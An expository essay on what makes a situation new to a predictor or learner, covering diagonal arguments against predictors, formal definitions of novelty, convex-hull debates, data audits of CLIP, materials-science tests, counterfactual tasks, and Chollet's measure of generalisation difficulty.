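1. Take any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one.
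2. Run it before anything has appeared, and write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Give it everything written so far, and write down the opposite of its next guess.
4. Repeat step 3 for ever.

The program is wrong every time. Yet the sequence isn't random or mysterious, because these instructions are themselves a program that produces it.

Take a program that predicts whichever digit has been more common so far and predicts 0 if there is a tie.

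| Seen so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 continues in this way for ever and defeats every guess, although a small child could see the pattern.

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted any such logic to eventually detect every pattern that a computer could produce, and he wanted a computer to be able to carry it out. The diagonal argument shows that no method can meet both conditions. Solomonoff induction detects all of these patterns, but no computer can carry it out.

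Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help. If the program gives 1 a probability of 70%, the next digit is 0, and if it gives both digits 50%, either can come next. The program never gives the right digit more than 50%, so it never learns the pattern. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that a predictor which makes random choices does no significantly better than tossing a coin, because the sequence can always continue with the digit it is less likely to guess.

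Putnam also wanted the language of inductive logic to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find that such a rich language conflicts with keeping the probabilities computable. If the language includes ordinary arithmetic, several natural systems produce probabilities that are not definable in arithmetic, and therefore not computable. The most natural way to weaken the requirements makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

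An ordinary physical device could carry out the diagonal argument. A box could contain a small computer, a copy of the majority program and a lamp. Each minute, the computer would turn the lamp on if the copy predicted "off", and off if it predicted "on". An agent beside the box that took its guesses from the majority program would be wrong every time, even if it knew every law of physics and had a full diagram of the circuits.

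The box needs an exact copy of the predictor, the same information the predictor has, and enough time to run the copy before each change of the lamp. Nobody could build such a box for a human predictor, because nobody can copy a brain. Weaker versions are common. For example, a spammer can buy the filter a company uses and reword a message until the filter lets it through.

### What a richer predictor costs

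The box defeats only one predictor. A second program could run the majority program, guess the opposite, and be right every minute. Legg confirms that for any sequence a computer can produce, some program predicts it correctly, and that program needn't be much longer than the one that produces the sequence.

But the second program would also fail against a box containing a copy of it. So every predictor fails on some sequence that another predictor can easily predict. The lamp's behaviour is new to one agent and completely familiar to another, although both can watch the same lamp in the same physical world.

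Legg also works out how long a program must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and learning a sequence means making only finitely many mistakes on it. For any predictor *k* bits long, another program can produce a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running a copy of the predictor and reversing its guesses. This program is *k* + *c* bits long, where *c* is a fixed number. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the sequence it gets wrong must have a complexity greater than *n*, so *k* must be greater than *n* − *c*.

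If *c* is 50, for example, a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 1,000 bits must be more than 950 bits long. This requirement applies only to learning *every* sequence up to the limit. A very short program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that begins with a long jumble and then continues with zeros for ever, and some of these are enormously complex.

Legg shows that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn to predict any sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and follows one whose output matches what it has seen. This would be hopeless in practice, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bit strings of up to 100 bits. The predictor must also contain the number of those programs that produce digits forever, and there is no general method for finding that number. Legg adds that, beyond a moderate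 level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such powerful predictors.

### New to the world, the senses or the agent

In 2021 a group of AI researchers proposed a general framework for defining novelty, which separates what is happening from what an agent can sense and from what it makes of it. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start with a record *E* of all the states of the world that an agent has experienced, including details that it couldn't perceive or has forgotten. They also need a measure *D* of how much two states differ for the purposes of a task, and a threshold *δ*. A state *w* is a *world novelty* if

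*D*(*w*, *e*) > *δ* for every *e* in *E*.

An *observation novelty* meets the same kind of condition, except that *D* measures only differences that reach the agent's senses. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent marks as new or fails to match to anything it knows.

When Aldrin landed on the Moon, the hard layer beneath the dust was already a world novelty for him because it was unlike any soil he had dug. It was still hidden, and Boult and colleagues call such a novelty *imperceptible*. It became an observation novelty when his sampling tube stopped after a few inches, and an agent novelty when he realised that soil did not usually behave this way. If he had blamed a faulty hammer, the layer would have been an *ignored* novelty. The opposite error is *faux* novelty, in which faulty equipment makes a familiar scene look strange although nothing relevant has changed.

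A change can make an agent's predictions wrong without affecting how well it does its task. Boult and colleagues found this when they tried their definitions on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by pushing itself left or right. The controller receives only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. It chooses each push by simulating what would happen next, using fixed assumptions about gravity, the length of the pole and other conditions. When the researchers made reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole without updating the controller, they were surprised that it balanced the pole just as well, even though its predictions were wrong. A steady sideways force did make it perform worse, because the controller then needed to push in a different direction.

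In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined novelty for a series of outputs rather than a single situation. They call a system *open-ended* for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. "Novel" means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, later outputs would become harder and harder to predict. "Learnable" means that studying more earlier outputs makes later ones easier to predict.

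Static on a radio isn't open-ended, because studying it never improves anyone's predictions of the next crackle. A ticking clock isn't either, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from it. A system that keeps designing new aircraft can be open-ended for a human engineer, who can find the designs both new and learnable. A mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with far better engineering may find nothing new in them.

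Boult and colleagues' definition can count every burst of static as new if it differs enough from earlier bursts. Hughes and colleagues would exclude the static because nobody can learn to predict it, but their definition can't classify a single event such as Aldrin's discovery because it needs a series of events. Both definitions depend on the observer, and both can be satisfied even if one probability distribution covers every possible history of the world.

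### Noticing that something is new

An agent can't compare a situation with the full record *E*, because *E* includes things the agent never sensed. It has to rely on what it can perceive, and it can miss a difference that is in plain view.

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a program that Dietterich and his colleagues trained to identify freshwater insects from photographs. It was about 90% accurate on the 54 groups it had learned, but the United States has some 1,200 species, and samples from streams also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011 his team estimated how well the program could flag insects of kinds it had not learned. If it were set so that the two error rates were equal, it would miss 20% of new insects and wrongly flag 20% of familiar ones. In a sample with 90 familiar insects and 10 new ones, it would then flag 18 familiar insects and 8 new ones, so most of its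 alarms would be false. Dietterich concluded that the program was unusable unless this problem was solved.

Later networks did better, often by taking a low score for the best-matching category as a sign that an object is new. Dietterich argues that these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the trunk and ears would match and the wings would be ignored. An ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree might look new.

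Failed predictions can reveal novelty even when nothing looks strange. If the majority program kept track of its mistakes in predicting the box, it would count 20 in a row after 20 minutes. Someone guessing by tossing a coin would do that about once in a million attempts. The program could therefore detect that something was wrong with its assumptions without being able to explain what the box was doing. But it could do so only after making the mistakes, which doesn't help if the first one is fatal.

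### When to be cautious

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom whose size and thickness fall among those of edible species. A network trained on known mushrooms may confidently classify it as edible, but not eating the mushroom is better.

For a forager who values a meal at 1 and counts death as a loss of 100,000, eating an untried species of mushroom is worth the risk only if the chance that it is deadly is below about one in 100,000. Even after the forager had tried 1,000 harmless species, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next is deadly at one in 1,002, about a hundred times that threshold.

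How cautious an agent should be depends on how new the situation is, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the agent could recover from it. In Shepard's worked example, a worm one centimetre longer than one a bird knows to be edible has a 71% chance of being edible too. If a bad worm only tastes unpleasant, the bird should try the longer one, and a bird that refused everything slightly unfamiliar might starve.

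Caution can mean acting rather than doing nothing. A driver who meets an unfamiliar hazard on a motorway may be safer slowing down than stopping in the middle of the road. Lehman and colleagues mention aircraft that carry more fuel than the journey requires. The extra fuel costs a little on every normal flight, but it gives the crew more choices in emergencies nobody listed in advance.

They also argue that evolution can cope with unforeseen situations without detecting them. Evolution produces many varieties of organism, and those that can't cope die out. This can preserve a lineage, but it doesn't help the individuals that die. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved there. Invasive species are a biased sample, however, because people rarely hear about the arrivals that failed.

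An agent can often do better by asking for help. The forager's mushroom may be familiar to a local expert, who can identify it from its gills or spores. But the forager has to recognise the need to ask. If the mushroom looks just like one the forager has eaten for years, a rule to be cautious with anything unfamiliar will not prevent the mistake.

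## Whether a machine-learning test lies outside the training data

Researchers can sometimes examine all the data a machine-learning model was trained on, but they have no agreed way to decide whether a test is out-of-distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that nobody has definitively established best practices for detecting shifts in real data with many features. Researchers mostly rely on intuition, assuming, for example, that drawings are new to a model trained on photographs, or that compounds of oxygen are new to a model trained without any.

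### Drawing a boundary around the examples

Geometry seems to offer a more objective standard. Each example can be represented as a point, with one coordinate per feature. With one feature, such as height, the examples cover the range from the shortest person to the tallest. With two features, they cover the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The equivalent shape in any number of dimensions is the *convex hull*, which contains every example and every weighted average of examples. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. Many researchers expected models to do well inside and badly outside.

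Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that almost no new data point falls inside the hull once the data have more than about a hundred dimensions. Suppose someone takes 1,000 unrelated measurements from each of 1,000 people. A new person has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a record high or low on any one measurement. Over all 1,000 measurements, the chance of at least one record is about 86%, and any record puts the person outside the hull. An unusual combination of measurements, such as a height of 195 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms, may also put someone outside the hull even if neither is a record.

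For points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly

2^(*d*/2) ÷ *d*.

That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

Photographs aren't spread evenly through a ball, so the researchers also tested real pictures. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network represents each picture with 512 numbers. When they compared pictures using ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty.

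These were ordinary test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that, by this definition, learning from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are the same. The hull is therefore as useless for identifying new situations as the view that every situation is new.

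Counting a case as new whenever it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is not a weighted average of training examples, can give odd results. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 answer sheets. By this test, someone who has studied 1,023 of them still has to extrapolate to the last one, because no average of the others equals it. The test can also err in the other direction. Averaging a training photograph of a cat and one of a bridge pixel by pixel produces a double exposure that is inside the hull by definition, although the training data may contain nothing like it.

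When features outnumber examples, the hull has no volume. For example, three points in a room form a triangle with no thickness, and a fourth point will almost never lie on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" in such cases. *Over-parameterization* (2022) keeps the hull but considers how far outside it a case lies, and calls the extent of extrapolation in image classification "significant yet limited". A distance is more informative than a yes or no, but someone has to choose how to measure it.

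Balestriero and colleagues seem right to conclude that falling outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't predict poor performance, since the inputs that successful models handle are nearly always outside it. But this doesn't show that models cope well with the unfamiliar, because most of the cases they tested were unfamiliar only in that they lay outside the hull.

### CLIP without the drawings

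OpenAI's CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, attracted attention partly because it recognised objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier models did. Researchers had designed tests on such images to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. But CLIP learned from 400 million pictures from the web, where sketches are common, so the same tests may not have been out-of-distribution for it.

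Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 3% of the pictures in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION-400M. The researchers removed repeated pictures from the collection, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every web picture that was even more similar to the sketch, so the remaining collection was no closer to the test than ImageNet was.

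This removed 8.3 million pictures. A copy of CLIP trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% for a copy trained on everything. A model trained only on ImageNet and equally good at photographs would get about 14%, judging by the usual relationship between photograph and sketch scores. The near-matches evidently helped, but they explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

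The audit had removed sketches of dogs that looked like the test's, but left other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million sketches, paintings and other *renditions* remained in a collection pruned in this way against six tests at once. So they set out to remove all renditions.

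They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, mainly by texture. Pictures that kept fine textures counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. They used these labels to train programs to sort the rest, with settings strict enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted in a trial were correctly sorted. This gave 57 million natural pictures. They also cleaned the tests, several of which mixed the two styles. They then trained copies of CLIP on collections of equal size.

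| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing the style from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce it on natural pictures. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap over that range. Photographs did help somewhat with recognising drawings. A model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, and 17.8% is still far better than guessing.

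The second audit is a better test of whether CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data. But the two results are compatible, because they use different levels of description. The first audit checked whether the training data contained a picture very similar to the test picture, while the second checked whether they contained any pictures in the same style. Even in the stricter collection, an error rate of 2% among 57 million pictures means that more than a million are misclassified.

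### Materials without oxygen

Materials scientists use models to predict a compound's *formation energy*, the energy it gains or loses in forming from its elements. They often test such a model by leaving every compound that contains a particular element out of the training data, then having the model predict the formation energies of those compounds. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports more than 700 similar tests, which left out elements, rows or columns of the periodic table, or types of crystal symmetry. The tests used three databases with between 76,000 and about a million entries each.

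Most of the tests were easy. Li and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. Both describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so they place iron between its neighbours even when the training data contain no iron compounds. A language model given the same materials as text did worst on most of the left-out-element tests, although it had done well on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it had no built-in information about which elements resemble each other.

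The main exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. To explain them, Li and colleagues distinguished two meanings of out-of-distribution. A test is *statistically* out-of-distribution if any attribute is distributed differently than in training, which was true of all 700 tests. It is *representationally* out-of-distribution if the test cases fall outside the region that the training cases occupy in the representation the model uses. They reduced each representation to two dimensions and measured how densely the training cases surrounded each test case.

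When compounds containing oxygen were left out of the training data, 87% of them fell in sparse regions of the map, where the model scored close to 0. It scored above 0.9 on the few that fell in dense regions. By contrast, 92% of materials with five or more elements lay in regions that the training data covered well, although other researchers had presented success on these materials, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models.

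More training examples made the errors on hydrogen compounds worse, although step 4 of the shared-distribution argument suggests that more examples would fix such failures. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, none containing hydrogen, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. The model was increasingly fitting patterns that held for the training materials but not for hydrogen compounds.

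The flat map is the weak point of this study. Balestriero and colleagues had tried eight methods of flattening data on points that each lay outside the hull of the others, and the maps wrongly made them look like interpolation. Li and colleagues used a different method, but it may have the same fault. They also had to choose a density cutoff, and density didn't match the errors perfectly. And because the map comes from the trained model, a compound can be inside the familiar region for one model and outside it for another.

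Still, the map separated hard cases from easy ones within a single test, which the hull can't do. It did so using the materials' descriptions, without the energies that the model had to predict.

### Changing the rules

Retraining a commercial language model without one kind of text would be enormously expensive, and outsiders don't have the training data, so researchers often change the task instead. For example, they may test addition in base nine, where 5 + 7 is written 13. Anyone who understands carrying can do it, but nearly all printed sums are in base ten. If a model adds well in base ten but poorly in base nine, familiarity probably explains part of its skill in base ten.

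Wu, Qiu and colleagues made changes of this sort to 11 tasks (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 had some success with the altered versions but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Other critics scrambled the alphabet in letter puzzles that language models had seemed to solve by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that models can generalise to the scrambled versions too (*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, 2024).

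*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on problems that change familiar rules, such as by putting addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model with seven billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and one with three billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models reproduce what they have memorised, but a model that did only that would get every altered problem wrong, except where the old and new rules happen to give the same answer.

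Tests like these also combine the difficulty of using an unfamiliar rule with that of overriding an old habit. An altered rule is a concept shift, since the same written sum now has a different answer. A British driver in France has trouble partly because of years of practice on the left. A rule for an invented symbol would be equally unfamiliar but wouldn't contradict any habit, so comparing results on the two kinds of rule would show how much of the drop in performance comes from novelty.

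More recent models still have this problem. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six models could work out the long-run consequences of counterfactual premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms more often determine what would follow.

### Two operations on four letters

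Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what its training data contains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's artificial world has 26 letters and two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row.

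The models were right 100% of the time on the pairs of operations used in training. In another experiment, training included every pair except moving the first letter twice. The models had practised this move in other pairs, but their accuracy on the omitted pair was 0.01%. Their intermediate steps were correct, but their final answers were wrong. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

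Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that resembles Ben-David and colleagues' limit on the error. If errors are scored from 0 to 1, the expected error on the test is very likely to be at most

training error + 2 × Δ + a term that shrinks as examples accumulate,

where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. In the test with the missing pair, the two distributions have no case in common, so Δ is 1 and the limit is above 100%. It is then as useless as Ben-David and colleagues' limit was for the wooden blocks, and the case for brittleness depends on the experiments.

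Those are clear, but they use a tiny world. A model trained on only three pairs of operations has little need to learn how to combine operations in general, whereas web text contains combinations of many kinds. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by further training two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their puzzles and finding similar trends. They also found that the models quickly learned the missing pair when roughly 0.015% of the extra training examples used it.

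In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke complains that people keep asking whether a model is "really" reasoning, which he considers the least interesting question. The measurements are useful without an answer to it because they show which changes a particular model could handle, given a complete record of its training.

### Explanations after the fact

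No such record is public for large language models, so any failure can be explained as straying outside the distribution. A common complaint in online debates is that this explains nothing unless it predicts failures beforehand. Language models can combine things that never appeared together in their training text, and if every such combination counts as inside the distribution, it is hard to name anything outside it. Nobody could find a counterexample to the claim that models fail outside the distribution if "outside" just means wherever the model fails.

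A recent result on chess puzzles shows how hard the complaint is to meet. In *retrograde* chess, the solver works out from a position how the game must have gone. For example, if White's pawns on b2 and d2 have never moved, the bishop that starts between them on c1 can never have left. If it is missing, Black must have captured it there. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 12 hard puzzles of this type, with two attempts at each. The model failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. In some failed answers, it rejected legal histories or treated a temporary obstruction as permanent.

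Pricope hypothesizes that the web contains few worked explanations of such puzzles, which may well be true. To turn this into a prediction, someone could choose many kinds of puzzle that people find equally hard and rank them by how often worked solutions appear online before testing the model. If accuracy followed the ranking, the scarcity of worked solutions would be a good explanation for the model's failures. If the model also failed on puzzles with plenty of worked solutions, the failures would need another explanation.

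Even the ranking would be difficult to make, because a search for exact copies of a question misses paraphrases, translations and pages that discuss the answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes models that were asked about pictures they had not been given. The models described the pictures anyway, and sometimes went on to answer correctly. Mentioning the test's name raised their accuracy significantly, which suggests that they had learned the test's patterns and perhaps some of its questions.

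Keeping the questions secret may not be enough either. shash42 argues that a developer who knows only what a test is like can now produce training data to match it. The model would then be very familiar with the type of question, even though each question was new to it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The worst difficulty with ordinary tests is that their answers may be in the training data. Problems thought to be unsolved avoid this, unless someone solved them without anyone noticing. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can also confirm that an answer is right. AI systems solved many previously unsolved problems in 2026.

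One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two unknowns so that the value of either fixes the value of the other. Roughly, it states that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient method can tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, 2026, with a version for Lean. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

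Elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, offer a contrast. A curve's *rank* measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026).

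Neither the proof nor the record curves could have been in anyone's training data. Their methods differ, since the curves came from a known technique and the proof, in Moshkovitz's judgement, did not. The difference disappears again at the level of individual steps, because every step of a proof in Lean follows a small, fixed set of logical rules. The comparison of methods is the relevant one for someone asking whether AI can find methods that mathematicians lack, but the origin of the technique doesn't matter to someone who only needs a curve of high rank.

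Moshkovitz compared the proof with the constructions experts know, not with the training data. Outsiders can't search that data, so her opinion is probably the best evidence available, although an expert can still miss a precedent in a distant field.

We also can't work out a system's success rate from a solved problem unless somebody reports how many others it attempted. And an unsolved problem is still familiar in some respects. Mathematicians had written about the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years, so a model's training data could have included a great deal about it, possibly much more than about retrograde chess. That may partly explain why AI could settle a famous conjecture in the same month that GPT-6 Astra failed most of Pricope's puzzles.

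### Whose discovery it was

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to show that nobody already had the answer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

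CNN's "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (September 2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

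Both accounts could be true. The Copenhagen team may have had the finding first, and the agents may have reached it independently. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* uses Margaret Boden's distinction between *psychological* novelty, where an idea is new to whoever has it, and *historical* novelty, where nobody has had it before. A rediscovery is only psychologically novel, but it tests the discoverer's ability just as well as a first discovery does. If the agents got the idea from their instructions, it would not be novel in either sense.

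Some philosophers doubt that machine learning can produce deep novelty in science. Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that in molecular biology it can only extend existing theory, because biologists use existing concepts to label the training examples and interpret the results. Champion replies that a label can record that something happened without explaining it. In one of her examples, researchers trained a network on labels that recorded only where earthquake aftershocks had occurred. The network scored 0.849 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while existing theoretical models scored 0.583. Researchers then studied the network's predictions and identified three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all their variation.

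Her example from quantum optics uses a program that searched through arrangements of familiar laboratory parts, not a learned model. The physicists who ran it allowed two crystals and expected each to contribute three dimensions to an entangled state of light, for a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9. The program found an arrangement that gave ten, because the two crystals could act together in a way the physicists hadn't considered.

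Champion's argument is convincing about science, but it doesn't show how far a test lies from the training data, because a discovery can be important without being out-of-distribution for the system that made it. The aftershock network could have changed what seismologists thought worth investigating even if it had been tested on earthquakes much like those it had learned from. Plenty of out-of-distribution successes are also of no scientific interest.

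### What a claim of success has to state

Anyone who reports that a model has succeeded out of distribution should state what data they are comparing the test with. For the second CLIP audit, the comparison data was a collection of 57 million pictures that anyone can inspect. For a commercial model, the only basis for comparison may be that nobody had published a solution by a given date, which is a claim about the literature rather than the training data. The comparison should also cover whatever reached the model during the task, including search results and people's hints. The dispute over the enzyme system is largely about these inputs.

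The report also needs to specify the level of description at which the test lies outside the training data. CLIP got 44.8% of sketches right after the first audit had removed close matches from the training data, and 17.8% of renditions after the second had removed the style. Either figure could be reported as CLIP's out-of-distribution accuracy. They come from different tests and training sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure anything.

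Finally, it should list which features shifted, by how much, and which stayed the same. Yu and colleagues, like Arjovsky, consider some such restriction unavoidable. They also note that most image collections for this purpose vary only one thing, such as the style or the background. Success with a new style therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a new camera angle. The materials tests show that even a precise description like "one element left out" can cover both very easy and very hard cases, so it helps to also report how well the training data cover the test cases in the features the model uses.

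A test result is much easier to interpret with a comparison like the one in the second CLIP audit. There, the model trained without one style of picture scored 17.8%, while a copy trained on an equal number of pictures that included the style scored 39.6%. Without the second score, nobody could tell whether the first was low because the style was unfamiliar or because the pictures were difficult.

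*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) found that models that do well on familiar molecules don't always do well on unfamiliar ones, and recommends choosing the test to suit the model's intended use. A chemist who plans to make small variations on known drugs can reasonably choose a model by its accuracy on close relatives of its training molecules. A chemist looking for an entirely new family of drugs should leave whole families out of the training data and see which model is most accurate on them.

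## Tests built to be new to whoever takes them

Test designers can invent tasks that nobody has met before, instead of looking for gaps in a model's training data. Chollet set out a theory of how to do this in 2019 and published a first test based on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, has released two more. The latest consists of video games without instructions.

### Skill and what it costs

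A program could play a video game well by storing good moves for many positions and, in a new position, copying the move from the most similar stored one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that with enough data such a program could master any game without getting better at learning the next one. Programmers can also produce skill without learning by writing the right moves into the program themselves. So a high score may only reflect how much data or built-in knowledge the developers supplied.

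One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the battle game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks it has not prepared for. A task can be new to the system but not to the people who built it. In the 1960s, for example, Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests. The program had no experience of such puzzles, but Evans knew how they worked and had put the method into the code. Chollet calls success on tasks that are new to the system *system-centric generalisation*. He calls success on tasks that are also new to its developers *developer-aware generalisation*,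 and he thinks tests of intelligence should measure that.

### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet also defines how far a test goes beyond the training that preceded it. Let *H*(*a*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *a*, and *H*(*a* | *b*) the length of the shortest program that does so when it is given *b*. The *generalisation difficulty* of a task is

*H*(test solution | training solution) ÷ *H*(test solution).

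The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The result is 0 if the training solution already works on the test, and close to 1 if it is no help. The formula gives the fraction of the test solution that the training solution leaves unexplained, although Chollet describes it as the fraction explained.

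For wooden blocks, the shortest program that fits ten thousand releases in air outputs "falls". That program contains almost none of the law of buoyancy, so the generalisation difficulty of predicting what blocks do in water is close to 1, although the same law holds in both fluids. Chollet's developer-aware version also gives the shortest program the system's initial state. If the developers had built in the law of buoyancy, the difficulty would drop to nearly zero, even though the system's training included no releases in water.

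Chollet's example has two training points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The very short program "true if above zero" fits both, but it gets the test point wrong, which is at −0.1 and labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that being prepared for the future takes extra length. But the longer program would have failed if the boundary had been at zero, so length alone doesn't prepare a learner for the future.

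He measures priors and experience in the same units, as fractions of the test solution's length. Priors are what the initial system already supplies, and experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Roughly, a task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence, and he averages this over the tasks that people care about. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.4 and the other, which has to see the same things repeatedly, needs 1.0. The faster learner gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times the skill, and the slower one gets 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 times the skill.

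Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can compute *H* for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With perhaps a thousand more bits of instructions, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest program is over a million bits long. A program of about 11,000 bits would then print a string that requires more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

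Any program that works sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But generalisation difficulty divides one length by another, so if both estimates may be too high, the ratio could be too high or too low. The lengths also depend on the programming language, which matters most when solutions are short. Chollet expected only a "computable approximation" of his formula to be usable, and he listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty among the weaknesses of his first test.

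### What people bring to a new game

People do very well at unfamiliar video games, but they draw on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on this knowledge. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed how things looked but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, who played once and knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

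| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
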